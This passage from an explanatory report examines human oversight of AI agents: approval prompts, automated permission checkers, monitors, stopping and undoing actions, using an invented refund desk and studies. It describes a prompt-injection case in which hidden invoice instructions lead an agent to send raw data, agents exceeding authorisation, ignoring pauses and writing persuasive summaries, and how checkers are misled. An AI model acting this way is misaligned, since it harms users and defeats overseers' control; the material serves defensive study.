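The difference between advice and action matters much more on the road. When a navigation app suggests a turn, the driver decides whether to take it and remains responsible for driving. A vehicle that makes the turn itself needs approval first. Reed and colleagues cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification for automated vehicles and their operators, including what amounts to a driving test for the vehicle. The principles for approval must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

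This makes sense where no person could approve each movement in time. Whoever certifies the vehicle then makes the important judgement before the journey, and needs evidence about how it drives. Reed and colleagues caution that such rules are specific to the activity they govern, so they are not a ready model for general-purpose agents. For example, there is no recognised test for an agent that issues refunds.

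### Whether oversight duties become a formality

Reed and colleagues doubt that duties of oversight will do much by themselves. These duties require an organisation to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. But an agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal, which makes its failures hard to foresee, and it cannot reliably explain what it did, which makes them hard to correct. Governance may then become a "performative exercise", in which a regulator can confirm that a company ran a test and completed its paperwork without learning whether either made the system safer.

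Reed and colleagues add that good monitoring can create legal risk. If a bank discovers that its lending software is biased, its own records may be evidence of breaches under the AI Act, the GDPR and financial rules. They conclude that companies will prefer not to know about such problems, but they infer this from incentives and offer no measurements of how companies behave. The incentive is also weaker where the law requires a result. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for complying and requires them to demonstrate that they do, so ignorance shouldn't help them much. Reed and colleagues reply that regulators often soften such duties in practice, for example by being more lenient with companies that followed official guidance.

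The best answer to their worry is to turn the duties into testable requirements, some of which Reed and colleagues themselves suggest. They want reviewers to have live access to logs and test results, a clear route for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend the system. Several items in Article 14 can be tested too. A shop can plant errors to test for automation bias, and it can test the power to override by timing how long a supervisor takes to reverse a refusal. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which would be a good place to include such tests.

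Reed and colleagues also propose, as a provisional standard, that the AI itself should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. This is sensible but doesn't specify which human. The refund software alone does worse than clerks working with it, but it might still do better than clerks working without it. Comparing average performance would also hide any group of customers whom the software treats worse than a clerk would.

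### One wrong refusal

Take the nurse whose honest claim the software refuses because she filed it at night.

The decision was solely automated if the software sent the refusal itself, but if a clerk clicked "accept" first, the shop will say that a person decided. How often the clerks catch planted errors would be better evidence of that than how often they accept the software's recommendations. Even if no person really decided, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the refusal had a legal or similarly significant effect on the nurse. The GDPR's own examples are refused credit applications and online recruitment, and the refusal of one $80 refund may not be significant enough. Closing her account for suspected fraud would be more likely to qualify.

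Oversight that was only a formality would still look respectable here, because the shop has a written policy, a log of the refusal and a named shift leader. But when the nurse complains, the shift leader sees only the words "refused: high risk" and sends her a standard apology.

With testable duties, the complaint goes to someone who can see the evidence and pay the claim, and the shop checks that this person meets a deadline. That person also records the reason for each reversal. If reversals cluster among claims filed at night, the pattern is reported to the manager who set the envelope, and the shop can work out who should answer for it. The supplier should answer for it if it knew that its model relied on filing times and didn't say so. If the supplier disclosed this and the manager let the software refuse claims anyway, the manager should answer for it. The shift leader is at fault only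 if she saw the pattern, could suspend refusals and did nothing. If nobody tested for the pattern, the shop is at fault for not assigning the job. The nurse should get her $80 without waiting for the shop to work out which of these happened.

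## Placing human approval where it works

A person who must approve the software's refusals can stop a wrong one before it reaches the customer, while a complaint can correct it only afterwards. But people who approve a long series of actions catch few of the bad ones, so a shop may keep more control by requiring approval only for well-chosen actions than by requiring it for everything.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

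Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask its user for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this protected people. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

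The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a second AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six. The testers and auto mode therefore tended to miss the same commands.

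This result has several limitations. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work. They all did the same kind of task and each saw one blatant danger, so the result is weak evidence about subtle errors. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment, and a catch rate means little without that figure.

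Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Review at the refund desk pays for itself on claims above $100 if reviewers catch half of the errors. If they catch 13.6%, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.04 × 0.136), or about $368, and a $2 review of the average $80 claim would prevent an expected loss of 44 cents. At 5%, the threshold is $1,000. Each of the five reviewers handles 200 claims a day, so three quarters of their decisions come after the fiftieth claim. Planting errors among the claims would test whether refund reviewers do better than Anthropic's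 testers.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble between AI agents and people's files, and traced 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

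Checking more doesn't help if the checks can't reveal the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) observed 36 programmers overseeing a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have.

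The programmers mostly didn't notice that their checking had failed. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their attention may also have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is worrying for a refund desk where reviewers see 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

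People can do much better than 13.6% in easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach. They had good reason to stay alert, because they saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and overreach was frequent.

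Yan also tested two ways of asking less often, and neither gave better protection. When a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to a person, participants blocked 54% of the overreach. When participants wrote their own rules beforehand, the figure was 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked.

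Every action that read private data was overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose that option. They did not know which actions would come up that day, and "ask" must have looked like the careful option, but it only postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

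### Approving plans instead of single steps

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that an agent should ask for approval of its plan and ask less often about each step. Users see the plan while they are still thinking about the task, and it explains the purpose of the steps as well as listing them. They also make one decision instead of answering dozens of prompts in a row.

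However, the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often people catch bad plans. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design or has changed her mind, and a long plan contains more to object to than a harmless command. Testing whether people spot bad plans would require planting faults in plans and measuring how often reviewers notice them.

Interviews suggest that many people don't read plans closely. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another described a plan that looked sound but was impossible because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's documents. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent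 will follow it. One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the work.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes plans easier to question. It lists the assumptions behind a plan and the evidence for each, the choices made and the alternatives rejected, and the tests that will show whether each part is finished. It also lists the sources the agent could not reach, and this might have exposed the missing network restriction. Sixteen developers compared the tool with the ordinary plan screens of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new tool they reported more control, and more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it, but they also took longer. The study included no planted faults, so it doesn't show that developers caught more faults with the tool.

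At the refund desk, a plan might cover 60 customers who bought a kettle that its maker has since recalled. The software proposes to pay each customer $80 if the kettle's serial number is on the maker's list, or $4,800 in all. Suppose the plan has a 4% chance of being wrong, which would lose the shop the full amount, and the reviewer would catch only 13.6% of wrong plans. Reading the plan for ten minutes costs about $7 and prevents an expected loss of about $26. Reviewing the 60 claims one by one would also prevent about $26 at the same rates, but it would cost $120 because each reading would cover only $80 instead of $4,800.

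Approving the plan as a whole also concentrates the risk, since a mistaken approval loses $4,800 at once. The approval gives little protection unless the payment gate enforces it by accepting only the listed orders, at the listed amounts, up to the approved total. The software then needs a new approval to add a sixty-first customer.

Long tasks may also need an approval partway through. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show that people caught more errors this way.

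### Showing the reviewer what the action adds up to

A reviewer can read an approval request carefully and still approve something harmful, because the evidence of harm may be in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows instead of the totals.

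The proposed remedy is a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which relies on a separate monitor. The monitor records what the agent actually did and ignores the agent's own account. It also tracks where the contents of each file came from. When the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the file inherits the recorded history of all of them:

history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input *k*)

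This rule is deliberately cautious. A file counts as descended from the raw invoice rows if the agent read them while making it, even if none of them ended up in it. Before each important action, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's original instruction, and returns one of three verdicts:

- *Allowed:* the history is complete and the effect breaks no instruction.
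- *Violation:* the effect breaks an instruction.
- *Unknown:* the history has gaps, so the monitor can't tell.

The separate "unknown" verdict is valuable because many systems would treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. The reviewer does not see the verdict. The screen shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence or two describing its effect, with links to the supporting events. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, and has to judge whether that breaks the instruction.

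A study with 80 volunteers compared this screen with three others. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the action's details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
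| Chronological log | The details, the user's instruction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved harmful requests less than half as often with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and most of the drop came from giving them more facts. The arrangement of those facts may also help, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

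The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were harmful, so professional reviewers who rarely see a harmful request could do much worse. The better screens also made people refuse slightly more harmless requests. Even so, the result is evidence that a low catch rate is partly due to the screen. At the refund desk, "Refund $140 to the original card" looks harmless, but a reviewer could spot the problem if the screen showed "This customer has already had a replacement and $40 in credit, and would now have received $320 for a $140 coffee machine."

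The monitor can also block actions itself. In tests with two small language models, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without it, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks when the monitor was on. The loss was much larger when the monitor's record had gaps, because blocking every "unknown" reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. It therefore seems better to send those cases to a person.

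### Whether an automated check keeps people in control

If an automated check can catch more bad actions than people do, a company might let it give the approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. A quick filter that leans towards blocking screens each action first, and the model reasons at length only about those the filter flags. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

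In tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated vague evidence as permission. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the check might let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to this check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

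OpenAI has built a similar check for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stay within a closed working area where the agent needs no permission. Without the automated reviewer, a person would be prompted to approve each of the remaining 720. The reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way in four of those seven cases and asks a person in the other three.

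Supporters of this arrangement argue that it gives people more control than constant approval. People set the boundary, software monitors it without lapses from fatigue, and the few questions that remain get proper attention. Constant approval also leads some users to turn off their protection. The check denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees security. They report that their testers misled it, and they warn that it can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions.

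Critics can object that the judgement has only moved to another fallible model, while a person stays formally in charge of decisions that no person made. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement, for properties that require no judgement. They also worry that people lose the skill to oversee a system as they do less of the work themselves. A reviewer who answers three questions a day has time to think, but may no longer know the work well enough to answer them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a related danger, that automated monitors have gaps which people can't fill once they have lost the capacity to review.

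The critics' best evidence comes from an independent test of three products. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated checkers in Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex approved 54%, 80% and 93%, respectively, of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Switching to stronger models did not consistently help.

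These figures are compatible with auto mode's 89% because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic's testers faced commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker had to guess. When Yang and colleagues added one statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers wrongly blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents redid 384 tasks with this statement in their instructions, they proposed no unauthorised actions.

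This shows where people's effort is best spent, though it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and Yang and colleagues took their statements from its answer key, so the statements were more complete than a busy manager's would be. Some errors also persisted under clear rules. In one run, Codex's checker identified 30 medium-risk actions as unauthorised but approved 16 of them, and its stated reason was nearly always that they were small or easy to undo.

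Hiding information from the checker can also make it miss unauthorised actions. Even with clear rules, checkers that couldn't see the results of the agent's earlier searches missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because the command contained only a number, which didn't show whose job it was. Checkers that could see those results missed 4%. But attackers can plant instructions in search results, so Anthropic withholds them from its checker.

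To win the argument, supporters need outsiders to measure these checks on real work, counting subtle errors and false alarms as well as blatant dangers. They also need a fairer comparison, because the experiment with 1,053 testers compared a well-designed machine with people reviewing in nearly the worst conditions, with many prompts and little information. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but points to the 11% it misses and asks for independent confirmation. He would put more effort into keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

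Critics need to show that people who see a few well-prepared cases catch a useful share of what the machine misses. Six out of 116 is discouraging, but those testers were clicking through prompts. To support the worry about lost skills, critics would have to test the same reviewers over months, with and without an automated check.

So far, the evidence favours automated checks over people who click through long series of prompts, which is a low standard. It does not show that the checks alone preserve human control. People have control only if they set the limits on what the system may do, and a checker that guesses at unstated limits is setting them itself. If a manager has written the limits down, the checker mostly applies a human decision. The refund desk is in a good position because its gate enforces most of the written limits exactly and needs a model only for questions of interpretation.

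### A procedure for the refund desk

1. *Choose what to ask about.* The shop should settle as many cases as it can with "allow" or "never". *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example from software for scientific computing, in which reading data never needs approval but submitting a workflow always does, even if the user has switched off routine confirmations. At the refund desk, payments above $200 and plans that cover many claims should go to a person, as account closures already do. Reviewing a claim just above $200 pays only if reviewers catch at least a quarter of the errors. If they catch only 13.6%, the shop should improve their screens and workload before it thinks about raising the ceiling to $368.

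2. *Choose who decides.* Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose handling all approvals in one shared service that determines when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of answer is needed and through which channel. They offer a design without a user experiment, but it would let the shop change a threshold in one place. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not gain from saying yes. A clerk with a bonus for claims closed per hour is a bad choice.

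3. *Ask at the right moment.* The software should ask before it commits to a plan, and again before any step that nobody can undo. It should group related claims so that one person sees them together. If 50 claims a day exceed $200, each of the five reviewers gets ten, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Where the volume stays high, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, though the shop would have to test whether a break restores the catch rate.

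4. *Show what matters.* The screen should quote the rule that applies, give the exact amount and recipient, state what the customer will have received in total, and link each statement to its evidence. If the carrier's record is missing, the screen should display the gap. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the software's.

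5. *Test the whole chain.* Planted errors should enter before the automated check, so that the shop learns what share gets past both the machine and the people. In Anthropic's experiment, this share would have been 110 of 1,053, or about 10%. The shop should also compare the start of a shift with the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, it needs about 105 planted errors at each end of the shift, or three weeks' worth at ten a day. A fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 at each end. Ghanem would also test whether reviewers can still find planted errors without the software's help.

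6. *Use the results carefully.* A run of missed errors should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests are also workplace surveillance, and that people learn to game any measure that affects their pay. They see a similar risk in the software. If its developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train it on them, it may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers wave through. The shop should therefore score the software against blind samples and later outcomes, and keep the reviewers' clicks out of its training data.

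## Stopping, overriding and undoing

About a tenth of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past both the testers and the automated check. No approval procedure catches everything, so people also need to be able to intervene after the software starts to act. How well this works depends mostly on how soon they notice the problem and how much of the damage they can undo.

### Six ways to intervene

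When something looks wrong, a shift leader at the refund desk could do six things. The times below are rough guesses for this invented desk.

| Intervention | At the refund desk | What the person must know | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The software starts no new refunds until someone lets it resume | That something looks wrong | Seconds |
| Stop | The software shuts down and needs a restart | Whether the fault justifies a restart, and which payments are half finished | Seconds to stop, perhaps an hour to restart |
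| Narrow the limits | The ceiling drops from $200 to $50, or phone claims go to clerks | Which claims are going wrong | About half an hour |
| Change one case | A clerk pays a claim that the software refused | The facts of that claim | Three minutes |
| Take over | Clerks decide every claim | The state of each open claim, and how to do the job | An hour or more to bring in enough clerks |
| Reverse | The shop recalls payments or asks customers to return the money | Which payments were wrong, and who received them | Days or weeks |

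*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by mental effort. A pause is the easiest, because the person only has to decide when the system should resume. Taking over or correcting one decision is a little harder, though people can often rely on routine. Changing a rule or threshold takes more thought, because the person has to predict what the change will do. The hardest interventions take effect later or affect several automated processes at once. Herrmann derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it. The ranking also leaves out the labour an intervention requires. Taking over the refund desk is simple to understand but needs five clerks who can still do the work.

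Herrmann writes that people tend to let a doubtful process run rather than use an emergency stop, because restarting can be slow and expensive. He wants a less disruptive option that suspends the system briefly and then lets it carry on. His example is the automatic brake in trucks, which sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway. Some drivers switch it off there and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake for a set time would solve this. The refund desk should have a similar pause, but one that lasts until a person ends it, because a shop with a faulty refund system is safer with the system off, whereas a truck is safer with its automatic brake on.

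An organisation also has to decide which interventions each person may use. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of authority over a robot: approving every action, approving only the actions that the system refers to a person, interrupting at any time, taking direct control, and reviewing afterwards. Only the authority to interrupt or take control lets someone change an action already under way. A shift leader who may only review could find wrong refunds but could not stop the system from issuing more.

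Even full authority to override a system is of little use to someone without the time, knowledge and skill to do it. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, a person taking over needs to learn what the system is doing, what has gone wrong, what the system can no longer do, which actions are available and how much time is left. Someone must also record who is in charge, or the person and the system may each leave the work to the other. If clerks take over the refund desk without knowing which open claims the software has already paid, they will probably pay some twice.

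### How much harm happens before the stop

A simple calculation estimates the loss before an intervention takes effect:

loss before the stop = actions per hour × share wrong × hours until stopped × loss per action

Suppose a fault makes the refund desk pay every claim, including the 30% that it should refuse. Someone notices after four hours and needs another half hour to stop it. At 100 refunds an hour, the desk makes 100 × 0.30 × 4.5 = 135 wrong refunds and loses $10,800. A shop that handled 10,000 refunds an hour and took as long to stop the fault would make 13,500 wrong refunds and lose $1.08 million.

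Most of this loss happens before anyone notices, so a better alarm would save the refund desk much more than a faster stop button. Noticing the problem after one hour instead of four would save $7,200, while cutting the time between noticing and stopping from half an hour to five minutes would save $1,000.

Automatic measures can reduce the loss without waiting for a person to notice:

- **Rate limits** reduce the number of actions per hour. Halving the refund desk's speed would halve the loss to $5,400, but half of the customers would get no answer that day. A rate limit is more useful against sudden surges than against a fault at normal volume.
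- **Spending caps** limit the total. The refund desk's $6,500 hourly cap, if it suspends the software, holds the loss to $1,950 however long people take to notice. The larger shop would need a much higher cap because its valid refunds alone come to $560,000 an hour. With a cap of $650,000, it could lose $195,000 before the software stopped.
- **Automatic stops** react to a suspicious pattern. The refund software normally pays 70% of claims, so the shop could suspend it after 30 payments in a row. If claims are independent, this would happen by chance only about once in five months. With the fault, it would happen within about 18 minutes, after roughly nine wrong refunds worth $720.

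The larger shop would see 30 payments in a row by chance on most days, so it would have to wait for 40 in a row. That would give a false alarm about every seven weeks and limit the loss to about $960, far less than the cap allows. But automatic stops work best on the faults their designers anticipated. If a subtler fault made the refund desk pay 90% of claims, a run of 30 would take more than two hours on average. A product recall could also set off the alarm by bringing in dozens of valid claims at once.

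*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests letting some automated safety systems stop agents, because these systems can react faster than people. It adds that operators need a safe way to resume work after an unnecessary stop. There is little evidence yet on how well such systems detect trouble. When conditions changed during simulated robot tasks, the safety layer that Qin and colleagues built reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. But they had set the monitor's average chance of detecting a violation at 60%, and it detected 61.3%, so the result shows what a monitor of that quality could achieve but doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

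### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The system was ordinary trading software, not AI, but it acted faster than people could follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

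The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. A technician updating it missed one of eight servers, and that server still contained an old, unused function. The function was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that triggered the stop. When the update accidentally activated the function, the server kept sending orders and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

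Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but staff didn't generally read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and exceeding it didn't automatically stop trading. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

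Staff made the fault worse while trying to fix it. While the system was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

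The fault cost an average of more than $10 million a minute. At that rate, staff should disconnect the system before looking for the cause, and they need permission to do so without asking anyone. The refund desk has more time, but its shift leader should have the same permission. An unnecessary ten-minute pause delays about 17 claims, which is a minor harm compared with letting a fault continue at $40 a minute.

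### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's February 2026 study also measured how often people interrupt Claude Code in ordinary work. It counted interruptions by turn, the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent run without any manual approval also rose with experience, from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

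Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a 2026 study, offers some support. It found that people sometimes stopped a web agent before it made a mistake, especially one they could not undo, and particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. Experience may therefore teach people when to watch closely. Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

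The same figures could mean that people review less. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The product's default settings at the time also pushed new users towards approving actions one at a time. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply missing context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

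Whether that rate of interruption is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting, which the study doesn't report. It would be plenty if 3% did, and alarming if 20% did. The study therefore shows that people use their ability to interrupt, but not that they catch the mistakes that matter. A better test would plant faults halfway through tasks and time how long users take to step in. The users were also mostly writing software, which they could test, whereas a shift leader watching refunds go out can't check them that way.

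### When stopping does harm

Stopping an action halfway can leave things worse than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose the refund software first marks an order as refunded and then sends the money. If someone stops it between the two steps, the customer gets nothing, and the clerk who answers her complaint sees that the order is marked as refunded. If the software sends the money first and someone stops it before it marks the order, it could pay her again after it restarts.

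*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping a robot immediately can be dangerous while it is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person. Engineers therefore have to work out the least risky state for each task, and the robot may have to set the load down or back away slowly to reach it.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains why the AI Act's requirement of a safe halt is hard to apply to agents. After a stop, actions already in progress may continue, and completed changes remain. Whether the result is safe depends on which part of the system was stopped and what information was preserved. For example, switching off the language model at the refund desk would not stop payments waiting in the bank's queue.

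*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, defines a clean pause as one in which the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels anything in the queue, saves a record of where it stopped, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the instruction but keeps working fails the test.

The refund desk might allow one exception and let the software finish any refund it has begun. At one claim every 36 seconds, this would usually risk only one wrong payment, which is better than leaving a customer's order partly processed. At Knight's speed, the same exception could have let thousands of bad trades through. The faster a system acts, the more important it is to make each action small and complete, so that stopping between actions leaves nothing unfinished.

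Agents that hand work to other agents are harder to stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping track of every task an agent starts or passes on, so that a stop reaches its helpers too. *The Law of Stop* also covers the channels through which agents communicate. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, a group of agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. An operator in that position might need to close the channel as well as stop the agents.

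### What anyone can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state from the state of the world. An operator can always return the agent to what it knew ten steps ago by deleting the later part of its working record, but whether anyone can reverse the agent's effects on the world depends on which actions it took in those steps.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with files. In the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware of it. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to report serious damage than a file they recovered quickly, so the 40% figure probably overstates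 how often damage is permanent. The findings are still a good reason to arrange for recovery before an agent starts work.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that uses staging and snapshots to let users reject or undo an agent's changes. With *staging*, the agent works on what looks like the real files, but its changes stay in a separate area until the user accepts them. If the user rejects them, the originals remain unchanged. A *snapshot* records the state after each command, so the agent or the user can go back one step without losing the whole session.

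In a test on 11 tasks whose commands had hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them because they were only staged. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and needed less attention from the user. Neither undoing nor rejecting changes helps if an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger, so the system has to block access to secrets beforehand.

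The refund desk could hold each payment for a few hours before sending it. With a four-hour hold, only refunds from the first half hour of the four-and-a-half-hour fault would have gone out. The shop would have lost $1,200 instead of $10,800, and the larger shop $120,000 instead of $1.08 million. Someone would still have to find the wrong refunds in the queue. Honest customers would also wait longer for their money, though most could probably accept that for an $80 kettle.

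Once the money has gone, the shop needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one. Database engineers have long used a design called a saga, which divides a long process into small steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against leaving the language model to work out the operation when something fails, because it may invent one or supply the wrong details. The shop should therefore decide beforehand that a wrong payment leads to a recall request to the bank, then a letter to the customer, and finally a write-off.

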